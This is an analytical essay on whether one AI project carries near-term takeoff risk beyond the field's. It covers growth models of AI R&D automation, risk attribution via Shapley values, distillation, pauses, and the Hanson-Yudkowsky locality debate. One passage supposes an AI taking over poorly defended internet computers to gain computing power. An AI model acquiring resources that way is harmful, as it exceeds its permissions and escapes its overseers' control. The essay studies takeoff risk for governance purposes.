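# Do Single AI Projects Carry Near-Term Takeoff Risk Beyond That of the AI Field as a Whole?

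## What would it mean for one AI project to carry its own takeoff risk?

An AI takeoff is a period in which AI capabilities grow much faster than their earlier trend. A takeoff counts as fast if it takes months or less. Most writers on the subject expect any takeoff to come from AI R&D automation, in which AI systems do a large share of the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. Each improvement then helps bring the next one sooner. The mathematician I. J. Good described a version of this in 1965 and named it an "intelligence explosion".

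An AI project is an organisation or team that trains AI systems under its own control, with its own staff, computing power and unreleased models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are examples, as are many smaller teams. The field is all of these projects together, including whatever they learn from one another. Most published forecasts of a takeoff concern the field, but people also call a single company or team a takeoff risk, which can mean several different things.

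### The loop that could drive a takeoff

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use Good's term "intelligence explosion" for an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. In their account, AI systems that get better and faster at research add to the research workforce, which then builds still better systems, and the cycle repeats. The cycle is fastest in software, because a company can use an improved model to develop the next one almost immediately, while better chips must first be made in factories.

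A single project's AI workforce could be very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10^13 tokens a day (a token is a word or a fragment of one). In a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI's tokens would amount to about 20 million researcher-days of work every day, give or take a factor of ten. This assumes that AI systems as good as expert researchers would cost no more to run than present systems. Present systems are not yet that good, but Anthropic reports that the share of its R&D work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

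Whether the loop speeds up or dies down depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Chan and colleagues write $A$ for the quality of AI software and $E$ for research labour, and let

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ measures how much extra labour helps, and $\beta$ measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the easy ones run out. Once AI systems do all the research, doubling software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that the same computers can run, so $E$ grows in proportion to $A$. The growth rate of $A$ is then proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$. If $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and if it is smaller, each takes longer. Chan and colleagues use $\lambda = 1.40$ and $\beta = 1.01$, which are averages of earlier estimates for three areas of AI research. With these values,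 each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, after which progress is more than ten times as fast as it is today.

That result is less certain than the arithmetic makes it look. It leaves out shortages of computing power and data, and it counts time only from full automation. In two of the three research areas, the 90% range for $\lambda/\beta$ also extends below one, where progress would slow.

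*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) adds a quantity that such equations omit, the generation time, which is how long one cycle of self-improvement takes. If the generation time stays fixed, growth can still be very fast but can't become infinite in finite time, however large each improvement is. The generation time might not shrink easily, partly because training runs can take three months or more. Ord also uses "recursive self-improvement" broadly, to include loops that only multiply the speed of progress by some factor and loops that soon die out, so a project can have such a loop running and never take off.

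The 20 million researchers belong to one company, while the values of $\lambda$ and $\beta$ come from whole research areas, with the number of publishing authors used as a proxy for labour. The equation works for either a company or a research area, but applying it to a single project assumes that the project alone could keep finding ideas about as well as an entire research community did.

### Speed and concentration

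Several projects could go through the feedback loop at the same time, or one could go through it alone. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith separates this question from speed in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which lists five things that people run together under "take-off": a fast transition, a discontinuous one (much faster than an extrapolation from history would have predicted), a concentrated one (leaving one actor with much more powerful AI than anyone else), explosive growth driven by AI feedback, and, more narrowly, one particular system improving itself. Any of these can occur without some of the others. For instance, a fast takeoff could happen without a feedback loop if somebody found a much better algorithm when the world already had far more computing power than the algorithm needed.

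Two hypothetical cases show the difference between a takeoff's speed and its concentration. Suppose five companies automate nearly all their research within the same few weeks, and each makes three years' worth of progress in the next six months. This takeoff is fast but distributed, because the five are still within weeks of one another at the end. Now suppose progress speeds up gradually everywhere over five years, while one company keeps its discoveries to itself and steadily pulls ahead. This slower takeoff is local, meaning that a single project gets far ahead of all others.

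*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes something close to the second case. It assumes AI will resemble the Industrial Revolution but move 10 to 100 times faster, with continuous growth spread among many actors. The leading companies then "go quiet," still using public research but no longer publishing their own. On those assumptions, a lead of four months to three years is equivalent to a thirty-year lead in the industrial era. Kokotajlo later decided that a key argument in the piece was flawed and wrote an improved version, *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. Whether or not the scenario is likely, it is coherent, and its takeoff is both gradual and concentrated.

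According to the wiki page *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky expects both an intelligence explosion and one project far ahead of the others, while the alignment researcher Paul Christiano expects the explosion but not one project far ahead. The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky on this at length, accepted that an AI economy would grow faster than today's but disputed how fast one AI system could grow relative to the rest of the world.

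The existing vocabulary does little to answer this question. In *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, "takeoff" covers roughly any way the world might develop as powerful AI arrives, while "foom", the traditional name for a sudden takeoff, assumes a single fast-rising AI. "Slow takeoff" is also misleading. The blog Astral Codex Ten discusses a 2023 forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson that people had called "slow", although in it AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs to all of them in about three years. The blog compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is gradual at every point but which nobody would want to ski down.

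Speed and concentration are separate questions, but speed can affect concentration. Lead time is the number of months a rival needs to reach the leading project's current level. If a rival is three months behind and progress becomes ten times faster, the rival is still three months behind, but those months now contain two and a half years of progress at the old pace. Ord expects recursive self-improvement to widen the capability gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind in this way. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, reports the same idea from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, that a project starting its takeoff just after the leader may still be far inferior when the leader finishes. Any claim that a project is "far ahead" therefore needs to specify whether the lead is measured in months or in capability.

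### Three claims inside one phrase

Calling Company A a takeoff risk could mean that it could pull far ahead of everyone else. This is a claim about local takeoff, and judging it requires knowing about A and about how quickly its rivals copy, hire away staff, or find the same ideas themselves. In the extreme case, A would gain what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete world domination. A could also pull far ahead without gaining that advantage. Grace points out that even an AI whose copies together outperformed all of humanity might not give its maker a decisive strategic advantage, because the copies could be working for many different owners.

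A speaker might instead mean that Company A will take off first, with others close behind. Suppose B and C trail A by four months and do not depend on A's work. All three take off, and A differs only in when it does. Someone watching A would see takeoff earliest. If A shut down, takeoff would come about four months later.

Saying that Company A carries its own takeoff risk could also mean that a takeoff would be less likely to happen anywhere if A did not exist. A's counterfactual contribution is the amount by which the field's total risk would fall without A. Estimating it requires comparing the actual world with one we cannot observe, in which A's staff, money and computers have gone elsewhere.

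The first two claims both require A itself to take off. A's stand-alone risk is the chance that it does so within a given period, whatever the others do. People tend to infer counterfactual contribution from stand-alone risk, but the two can differ greatly. Suppose A has a 10% chance of taking off by some date, and B is so similar that it takes off in exactly the same circumstances. Without A, the world's risk is still 10%, so A contributes nothing. Company C, by contrast, might publish excellent training methods but never automate its own research. Its stand-alone risk would be close to zero, but its contribution could be substantial. Carlsmith makes the related point that when companies release dangerous AI systems, each decision may add little risk, but the small risks can accumulate across many actors.

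Some internal company figures are more direct evidence about these claims than others. A project's speed-up is its current rate of capability progress divided by its rate in a stated earlier period. Because this compares the project with its own past, a company could triple its speed and still trail its rivals. Researcher uplift, which measures how much more a researcher gets done with AI help, is less direct evidence. Doubling programmers' code output does not double the pace of a project that spends most of its time waiting for experiments to finish.

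### What "near-term" has to specify

An estimate of the probability of takeoff "soon" cannot be checked without a start date, an end date and an event that outsiders could recognise. The event is the hardest of these to specify. Chan and colleagues acknowledge in a note that defining an intelligence explosion precisely enough to detect one is tricky, and they leave it to future work.

The evaluation nonprofit METR made one of the more careful attempts in a survey it ran with the Forecasting Research Institute. METR (2025) asked for the probability that, before 2029, "effective compute" would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. That would be at least a threefold acceleration. Effective compute accounts for both computing power and better algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power,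 and its algorithms need only half as much for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. The median answer was 20% among eight experts on AI forecasting and 8% among ten "superforecasters", people with strong records on general questions. METR calls the survey, which had only eighteen respondents, a pilot.

The wording of such a question matters a good deal. Any two-year period that ends before 2029 has to begin by the start of 2027. Suppose progress continued at its 2018–2024 pace until mid-2027, then tripled and stayed there. By the end of 2028, the best two-year window would contain half a year at the old pace and a year and a half at triple speed. That is five years' worth of progress at the old pace, compared with six for two full years at triple speed. The answer would be no, even though progress had been three times as fast for eighteen months. A large enough burst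 of progress in autumn 2028 could still make the answer yes.

METR's question also doesn't specify who does the accelerating. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) comes closer to describing a single project. It forecasts the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the best company engineer does, much faster and more cheaply, at "the leading AGI company" (AGI is artificial general intelligence), whichever company that turns out to be. To turn this into a claim about Company A, one would have to multiply by the chance that A is the leader at the time.

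### Why the answer matters

Governments and outside evaluators can monitor one project closely or try to govern the pace of the whole field. METR has published an assessment, dated October 2026 on its home page, of how far AI is accelerating research at one company, Anthropic. Companies also set acceleration thresholds, which are levels of speed-up or automation at which their own policies call for further safeguards or analysis. For the field as a whole, the nonprofit AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research down, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes a plan to assess each company "as an entity" and then combine the results to judge whether the industry "in aggregate" poses a significant near-term risk of loss of control over AI, which a takeoff could bring closer.

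If Company A could pull far ahead, it deserves close inspection because its rivals could not check it. If A would merely be first, inspecting it gives early warning about the other companies too, but a rule that slowed only A would gain roughly A's lead time before another company moved in front. If the concern is A's contribution to the field's total risk, the useful measures might have less to do with A's own automation than with what it publishes or sells. Chan and colleagues recommend stronger reporting and auditing for companies whose systems lead in AI R&D, as well as tools for verifying agreements to pace progress across companies and countries. They also warn that a badly designed power to slow research could let a government hold back every company except one it favours.

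## How can the field's total risk be divided among projects?

The field's total risk over some period is the chance that at least one project takes off, which can't be calculated from each project's stand-alone risk alone. If four projects each have a 5% chance, the total is 5% when all four would take off in the same circumstances, and 20% when no two would ever take off together. Between those limits, the total depends on how much the circumstances in which each project would take off overlap.

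The percentages in the examples below are illustrative, not forecasts. The examples also treat each project's takeoff risk over a fixed period as known, though it is hard to estimate.

### Four projects at 5% each

Suppose first that the projects are independent, so that one project's takeoff tells you nothing about whether another will follow. Write $p_i$ for the stand-alone risk of project $i$. The chance that no project takes off is the product of the chances that each one doesn't, so the field's total risk is

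$$P_{\text{field}} = 1-\prod_i (1-p_i)$$

If four projects each have an independent 5% chance of takeoff, the chance that at least one takes off is $1-0.95^4$, or 18.55%. With three projects it is 14.26%. Removing one project therefore lowers the total by 4.3 percentage points, which is that project's counterfactual contribution. This is slightly less than 5 because in some cases where the project takes off, another would have too. If removing Company A doesn't change the other projects' chances, A's contribution equals the chance that A takes off and no other project does.

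Now add a shared cause. Suppose there's a 20% chance that current methods are good enough for a takeoff at all. If they are, each project has a 25% chance of managing it, independently of the others, and if they aren't, no project takes off. Each stand-alone risk is still 5%, since 25% of 20% is 5%. But the total is now

$$0.20 \times (1-0.75^4) = 13.7\%$$

and removing one project lowers it by only 2.1 points. So A's contribution has halved even though nothing about A has changed. An inspector who measured A perfectly and reported a stand-alone risk of 5% would still not know whether closing A takes 4.3 points off the world's risk or 2.1.

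A shared cause also makes joint takeoffs more likely. The chance that two or more of the four projects take off is 1.4% if they are independent and 5.2% with the shared cause. In the latter case, A's takeoff raises B's chance from 5% to 25%, because it shows that the methods work. Someone who worries mainly about several companies losing control at once should find the shared-cause case worse, despite its lower total risk.

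### Shares that add up to the total

Counterfactual contributions don't add up to the field's total risk. In the shared-cause example, the four projects contribute 2.1 points each, or 8.4 of the field's 13.7 points. The remaining 5.2 points (not 5.3, because of rounding) come from cases in which two or more projects take off, so closing any one project would not prevent a takeoff.

Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, criticises counterfactual measures like this one because they give odd results when several agents are involved. Sempere's preferred alternative is the Shapley value, which comes from the game theorist Lloyd Shapley. To apply it to takeoff, imagine the projects joining the field one at a time, in every possible order. Record how much each project adds to the total risk at the moment it joins, then average over all the orders. In symbols, with $n$ projects in a set $N$, and $v(S)$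 for the chance that at least one project takes off when only the projects in $S$ exist, project $i$'s share is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The fraction is the proportion of orders in which the projects that join before $i$ are exactly those in $S$. In the shared-cause example, the first project to join adds 5 percentage points, the second 3.75, the third 2.8 and the fourth 2.1. Each project is equally likely to be in any position, so each gets the average, 3.4 points. The four shares add up to the total of 13.7%, apart from rounding.

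| Four projects, each with a 5% stand-alone risk | Field's total risk | Removing one lowers it by | Shapley share of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 18.5% | 4.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Shared cause | 13.7% | 2.1 points | 3.4 points |
| Would all take off in the same circumstances | 5% | 0 | 1.25 points |

For four identical projects, this method just divides the total risk by four, so it is useful only when projects differ. Company C from earlier publishes training methods but never takes off itself. If its methods raise A's and B's independent chances of takeoff from 4% to 5% each, the total risk is 9.75% with all three projects and 7.84% without C. C's counterfactual contribution is therefore 1.9 points, although its stand-alone risk is zero. A and B each have a counterfactual contribution of 4.75 points. The three contributions add up to 11.4 points, more than the total, because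 they count the same risk in full for both C and the projects that use its methods. The Shapley shares are about 1.0 point for C and 4.4 each for A and B, which add up to the total.

The right measure depends on the purpose. If a government wants to know how much closing C would reduce the field's risk, the answer is 1.9 points, not C's Shapley share of 1.0. Shapley shares are more useful for setting limits. A regulator who has decided how much risk the whole field may carry has to divide that amount among projects, and counterfactual contributions are poorly suited to this because they don't sum to the total.

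Bank regulators already face this problem. Rules meant to keep the financial system stable need to be calibrated for the whole system but apply to one bank at a time (Tarashev, Borio and Tsatsaronis 2009, *The systemic importance of financial institutions*). Their follow-up, *Attributing systemic risk to individual institutions* (2010), uses game theory to measure each bank's importance so that the measures add up exactly to system-wide risk. The journal version, *Risk Attribution Using the Shapley Value* (Tarashev, Tsatsaronis and Borio 2016), shows that a bank's share depends on its size, its own riskiness and how far its exposures overlap with those of other banks. It also proves that, other things equal, a bank's share grows more than in proportion to its size.

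That last result doesn't carry over well to AI companies and their computing power. A banking crisis usually requires many banks to lose money together, so overlapping exposures make one more likely. But a single project is enough for a takeoff, so with stand-alone risks held fixed, overlap makes a takeoff less likely. *Using Shapley's asymmetric power index to measure banks' contributions to systemic risk*, by Garratt, Webber and Willison, is a bit closer in form to the takeoff case, since it defines a crisis as starting when the system's losses pass a critical threshold. Even so, bank supervisors can draw on records of past losses, whereas for takeoff somebody would have to guess $v(S)$ for every possible combination of projects. Four projects have 15 combinations, and ten have 1,023.

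Researchers have applied Shapley values to AI risk, but not to divide it among companies. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) divides the risk in a group of interacting AI agents among the agents' individual actions. It measures each action against a safe baseline, so an action with no effect in any context gets a share of zero. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) divides the increase in cyber risk from AI among the risk factors in its models. Because those factors multiply, it works with the logarithm of the risk, where they add. Surveys of responsibility tend to assign it to whole classes of actor, which doesn't show how much belongs to OpenAI and how much to Google. For most of the risks in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, the respondents put primary responsibility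 on developers of general-purpose AI and on governments, regulators and standards bodies.

### What links the projects

The correlation between projects' risks is an empirical matter, and there are good reasons to think it's high. The leading companies train similar models with broadly similar methods, so if those methods can support a takeoff, they can probably do so at more than one company. Companies with similar amounts of computing power will also tend to reach a given scale at around the same time, and a published result reaches all of them at once.

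Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, offers some evidence of a common cause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that AI has been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because of AI R&D automation, which is starting to happen across the industry. If several companies sped up within months of one another, it is unlikely that each got lucky independently. But the timing alone doesn't show whether they sped up through a shared method or by copying or chasing one another.

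A project's share of the total risk depends on why its progress is correlated with that of other projects. If companies A and B both rely on the same public technique, removing A does little to B. If B copies A, removing A also slows B, but removing B does nothing to A. Both pairs of companies could look equally correlated from outside.

One well-documented form of copying is distillation, which means training a less capable model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with the company's model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It adds that distillation lets competitors acquire capabilities in a fraction of the time that independent development would take. Anthropic has a commercial interest in making these claims,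 but US government agencies have since made similar ones. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names the same three companies along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, says the copying goes back to at least late 2024, and concludes that it significantly shortens development.

The leading American companies have probably raised the stand-alone risk of competing projects without meaning to, though it is less clear by how much. A model trained on another model's answers will usually start out behind it, and the company that copied it still needs enough chips to run an AI research workforce. Theft of the model itself would transfer much more, because the thief would have the leader's actual system. Staff who change employers bring other knowledge, such as which experiments failed.

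*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* lists conditions that would spread advanced AI across many projects, including easy imitation and AI systems that can readily trade code or learned content. Secrecy would limit that spread. The same analysis suggests that companies may share less if a takeoff makes it more profitable to use an innovation internally than to sell it. If so, the links between projects could weaken just as a takeoff begins, and correlations estimated from years of open publication would be too high.

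### What happens when a project stops

The calculations so far remove one project and leave the others unchanged, but in reality its rivals would react, and even small reactions can outweigh the direct effect. In the example of four independent projects, closing A lowers the total by 4.3 points if the other three stay at 5%. If each rises to 6% because they pick up A's engineers, customers and chips, the total falls by only 1.6 points. At about 6.6% each, the total doesn't change, and above that, closing A makes a takeoff more likely. But if the race eases and each rival drops to 4%, closing A lowers the total by 7.0 points, which is more than A's stand-alone risk.

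Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* makes the case for replacement. It says that one company could pause immediately, but that this would mostly change who the front-runner is. It adds that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports a similar fear among American companies and policymakers, that slowing down alone would give China the lead.

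This argument is convenient for any company that wants to keep operating. It also assumes that everything a closed company leaves behind would go straight to its rivals. Its chips probably would, since someone will rent them, but its staff are less predictable. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic over what Coxon sees as a race between it and OpenAI, and said that neither is acting responsibly. People who quit for that reason are unlikely to join the other company.

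The opposing case is that a company could slow its rivals by stopping its own work. *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* imagines Anthropic pausing for three months, opening itself to outside verification and asking others to join. It argues that OpenAI and Google DeepMind would come under great pressure to follow, since their leaders have said roughly that they'd stop if others did, and that Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers couldn't catch up much in three months. Its best evidence is Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model, which the essay credits with a strong political reaction, including a call from the head of Germany's information security agency for a German AI safety institute. But holding back a release is a much smaller step than halting research, and as commenters pointed out, Mythos came with a specific danger that outsiders could understand. One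 commenter thought a company could make a lone pause only once, and that it would be very unlikely to spread.

A company's reason for shutting down might affect the field's risk as much as the shutdown itself. *A frontier AI company should shut down* proposes that a leading company close and announce that it considers its own product too dangerous to build. A commenter replied that only OpenAI or Anthropic could do this effectively, because a weaker company's announcement would look like an excuse for losing money. If that's correct, a company that closes with a warning lowers the field's risk by more than it would by going bankrupt. "The risk without A" then depends on how and when A disappears. If A had never existed, its past discoveries might have come later or from somebody else, but if A closes tomorrow, its rivals keep everything they've already learned from it.

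A company that is still running can also raise the risk at other projects by encouraging their work. When OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in 2024, it showed competitors that a particular kind of training worked well, and they put far more money into it. They didn't need to copy o1's outputs to do so.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) accepts that Anthropic has an effect of this kind, but thinks a different one outweighs it. He claims that a company known for careful practices attracts staff and customers, and that competitors then adopt the practices too. On his account, Anthropic can make the overall risk from AI lower than if the company did not exist, so its counterfactual contribution would be negative. Amodei also admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field." The essay's evidence is mostly Anthropic's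 own experience as its chief executive sees it, including conversations with recruits, so it shouldn't carry much weight on whether the balance is favourable. Overall risk also differs from takeoff risk. A company could make a takeoff likelier and sooner but less likely to end in disaster, in which case its contribution to takeoff risk would be positive and its contribution to overall risk negative.

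### When a project adds nothing beyond the field

Companies sometimes defend a risky decision by arguing that competitors are already creating the same risk, and several have written versions of this argument into their safety policies. For takeoff, the claim that A adds no risk is exactly true in two situations. In the first, A takes off only when another project would have done so anyway, and A's presence doesn't change the other projects' chances. In the second, rivals' reactions to A happen to cancel out A's own risk.

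It's also nearly true when the field's risk is already close to certain. The blog post *Marginal risk is BS* estimated that, with three to ten leading developers, each one's marginal risk should naively be 3 to 10 times lower than the total. A commenter answered with a deliberately bleak example about catastrophe, not takeoff. Three developers each have an independent 80% chance of building a superintelligence, and the first one built has a 10% chance of being safe. The chance of disaster is 89.28% with three developers and 86.4% with two, so the third adds only 2.88 points, far less than a third of the total. The blogger accepted the correction and replied that the naive figure works better when risks are smaller. The post had calculated an equal share of the total risk, while the commenter had calculated a counterfactual contribution.

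When each project's risk is small, the same arithmetic counts against the excuse that other projects are equally reckless. The post gives the example of a virus laboratory so careless that it has a 1% chance each month of causing a pandemic, alongside a second laboratory that is equally careless. If the two are independent, the monthly risk with both open is 1.99%, so each laboratory still adds 0.99 percentage points, almost its full stand-alone risk.

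Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, argue that, for present-day harms, a company that lowers its safeguards because a rival's are weaker leaves total risk unchanged only if several conditions hold. Risk must not grow with the number of people using weakly protected models, and the models must not be more dangerous in combination than separately. The company also has to judge its rival's capabilities and safeguards correctly, which is difficult when companies struggle to assess their own. The corresponding conditions for takeoff look at least as hard to meet. Another project running its own research loop adds another chance of takeoff, unless its success depends on exactly the same things as everyone else's. A company that claims its rivals would reach takeoff anyway also needs to know about the unreleased models they keep hidden.

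Some disagreements about marginal risk are about what counts as "the field" before the project is added. If the baseline already includes A's own earlier models, A will look nearly harmless however much risk those models added. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) notes that it's often unclear whether the baseline should include a company's own systems. It also warns against counting the models that competitors are expected to build, since each company might then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers are inconsistent about whether they compare a new model with a world without modern AI or with the riskiest models already available. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cautions that if the baseline moves up after every release, the absolute risk across all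 developers can climb undetected. *Marginal risk is BS* points out that if ten companies each add 1% in a month, together they have added 10%.

The claim that one company's restraint wouldn't matter can be true of each company separately and still be badly wrong about all of them together. If the four projects would all take off in the same circumstances, closing any one changes nothing, but closing all four removes the entire 5% risk. The shared-cause example shows a milder version of the same effect. Closing one project lowers the total by 2.1 percentage points, closing a second by another 2.8, a third by 3.75 and the last by 5. A company that stops alone therefore achieves the smallest of these reductions, and its rivals would shrink it further by hiring its staff. This makes Anthropic's stated position, that it would expect to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the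 same, easier to defend than the broader claim that its own restraint wouldn't matter.

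## Could one project pull far ahead of the others?

A project can pull far ahead only if it improves faster than its discoveries reach its rivals. The longest argument about whether that could happen is Hanson and Yudkowsky's late-2008 blog debate, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson wrote near the end that "the real sticking point seems to be locality", meaning whether rapid growth would happen inside one project or across many.

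### Yudkowsky's case for a runaway system

Yudkowsky compares two ways to use the interest on a bond. Someone who spends it gains a fixed amount each year, so total gains follow $y = mt$. Someone who buys more bonds with it gets exponential growth, $dy/dt = my$. Human brains have been like the bond whose interest is spent, since science and technology accumulate while the brains that produce them stay the same. An AI that rewrote its own thinking would be reinvesting. Technology already grows roughly exponentially with unchanging brains, so Yudkowsky expected it to grow faster than that if brains improved too. He thought self-improvement would either die out, because each improvement led to too little further improvement, or "go FOOM". He considered it very unlikely that diminishing returns would be exactly strong enough to keep growth smooth.

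The growth equation from Chan and colleagues, set out earlier, is consistent with part of Yudkowsky's argument, since it gives steady exponential growth only if $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are exactly equal. But growth that isn't steady needn't be sudden, and with their central values progress still takes well over a year to become ten times as fast. Yudkowsky's argument therefore needs further support to show that the acceleration would take only weeks.

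Yudkowsky suggested several possible causes of a sudden jump in an AI's abilities. One is a large gain in hardware. An AI on a thousand processors might be improving itself so slowly that its planned changes would take fifty years, then take over poorly defended computers on the internet or find a way to earn enough to rent a great many. Ten thousand times the computing power might make it only ten times faster at improving itself, but every later improvement would also run on all the new machines. Yudkowsky compared this to a uranium pile, in which the same reaction dies out if the pile is small and sustains itself if the pile is larger. Another possible cause is that an AI comes to understand AI theory as well as its builders do, and can redesign all of itself instead of adjusting parts.

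He was less rigid about timing than his reputation suggests. A 2 GHz processor core performs about $10^{15}$ steps in a week and $10^{19}$ in a century, and he thought that a takeoff, if it came, would probably look fast to humans. But he also wrote that a two-year takeoff would still be fast enough for his argument.

To explain why only one system would take off, Yudkowsky pointed to how AI worked in 2008. Researchers built systems on such different designs that nobody could buy ready-made knowledge and plug it into a new program. Even two copies of the same program would store what they learned about apples in different forms if they learned it separately. Improvements to a system's code would be even harder to sell, because they would fit only that code. AIs able to understand and adapt one another's improvements would already be good enough to do AI theory, and by then, he argued, the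 takeoff would have begun. So gains would stay with the system that made them and compound.

### Hanson's case for spreading

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that would build tools to help it build better tools, keep the results to itself, and emerge only when it could dominate most industries. He thought the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying this. Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could be used to improve computer tools, led a skilled team for years, and in 1968 demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. He then lost most of his funding, and the team broke up in the 1970s without displacing much. Hanson thought this was because good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

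One could reply that Engelbart's tools didn't do the thinking, whereas an AI would. Yudkowsky gave roughly this answer when he argued that Engelbart's loop wasn't recursive enough. That's fair, but it means the Engelbart case is weak evidence either way about systems that do their own research.

Hanson also listed, more generally, the factors that affect how far the best competitor in a field is ahead of the second best. The gap widens when resources are unequal, when early wins make later wins easier, and when designs depend on a few crucial choices. It narrows when information leaks, when competitors share standards, and when the same suppliers serve everyone. The first successful form of life seems to have wiped out every other form, but the gains from farming and industry spread more widely. Hanson thought this was mainly because information leaked more easily. Yudkowsky accepted the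 whole list and added to it, giving the most weight to how quickly a competitor's output becomes its own input.

The disagreement was therefore about how AI improves. Hanson distinguished a system's architecture, meaning its basic design, from its content, meaning the many smaller things it has learned. He argued that if developers share standard architectures and compete mostly by adding content, the AI sector might grow very quickly, but it is hard to imagine one project "zooming vastly ahead". To do that, a lone project would need many powerful architectural insights. Hanson supposed twenty, each doubling the system's effectiveness and so helping it find the next. Together they would multiply its power by about a million, which he called nowhere near enough. Elsewhere in the debate he estimated that a system able to take over the world would need about ten orders of magnitude more capacity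 than one human, which would take about 33 doublings even from a human starting point.

This arithmetic is a good test of the most extreme scenario, in which a single program goes from below human ability to overpowering everybody else. It is less useful for judging a company that already has thousands of researchers, a large share of the world's AI chips and a strong model, because such a company needs far fewer doublings to get well ahead of its rivals.

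Hanson held to this view in his later book *The Age of Em*. In a passage Muehlhauser quotes, Hanson compares the local scenario to a comic-book plot with a lone genius in a hidden laboratory. He argues that over 60 years of AI research, high-level architecture had made only a modest difference to system performance.

### Yudkowsky's partial concession

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky himself raised the best question for Hanson's side, which is why the most advanced country doesn't keep pulling further ahead of the others if knowledge earns increasing returns. His answer was that knowledge crosses borders. China was growing at about 8% a year and Australia at about 3% because China could easily import what others had already worked out. Early humans, by contrast, kept moving further ahead of chimpanzees because their genetic improvements couldn't pass to another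 species.

He then described two extremes. In the local one, a few leading projects keep their methods secret and use incompatible designs, and one of them finds an improvement that makes its gains self-sustaining. A rival that had been seven days behind is then separated from it by "a technological gulf". At the opposite extreme, many similar AIs can each earn more by selling an innovation than by keeping it secret, much as a novelist sells a book to thousands of readers and buys other books with the money. The AIs that are behind grow fastest, and none gets far ahead.

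Yudkowsky still leaned towards the local outcome, mainly because he expected very large returns when an AI reinvests its gains. If a trick brought superintelligence within five seconds of its discovery, the runner-up would be unlikely to find it in the same five seconds, whatever the rules on publishing. But he had come to see the distributed outcome as "not completely unthinkable", both because of Hanson's argument and because sharing ideas had made open-source chess programs improve faster. He also conceded that the two outcomes might be closely enough balanced for policy to decide between them.

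Yudkowsky never accepted that a distributed takeoff would be safe. He told Hanson that it is much easier to argue that AIs won't race ahead of one another than that AIs as a group won't race ahead of humans. Someone who agrees with Hanson that a single project is unlikely to pull far ahead can therefore still think the field's total risk is high.

### How the 2008 predictions have fared

Some of Hanson's and Yudkowsky's predictions can now be checked, and one retrospective scoring gave Hanson a slight edge overall. Yudkowsky did better on two points. He dismissed Cyc, which Hanson thought promising and which tried to give a computer common sense by having people enter facts by hand. He also expected AI to arrive before computer copies of human brains.

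Hanson did better on the three questions that matter most for locality. AI designs converged, as he predicted, and most leading systems now use the transformer, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017, so an improvement that one team publishes often works in many other systems. Computing power also turned out to matter much more than Yudkowsky expected. He had guessed that an ordinary desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as capable as a human's.

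Critics raised several objections to the scoring. Developers can sometimes combine two neural networks by averaging their weights, which resembles the trade in learned content that Yudkowsky doubted. But this generally works only if the networks share a starting point and early training, and companies mostly train new models from scratch instead of buying parts of old ones. Critics also said that modern chips sent back to 2008 would have helped less than modern papers, because researchers then didn't know what to do with more chips. Others doubted that Hanson had foreseen systems that learn broadly from raw text, given his enthusiasm for Cyc. Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky wrote many forecasts precise enough to settle these objections.

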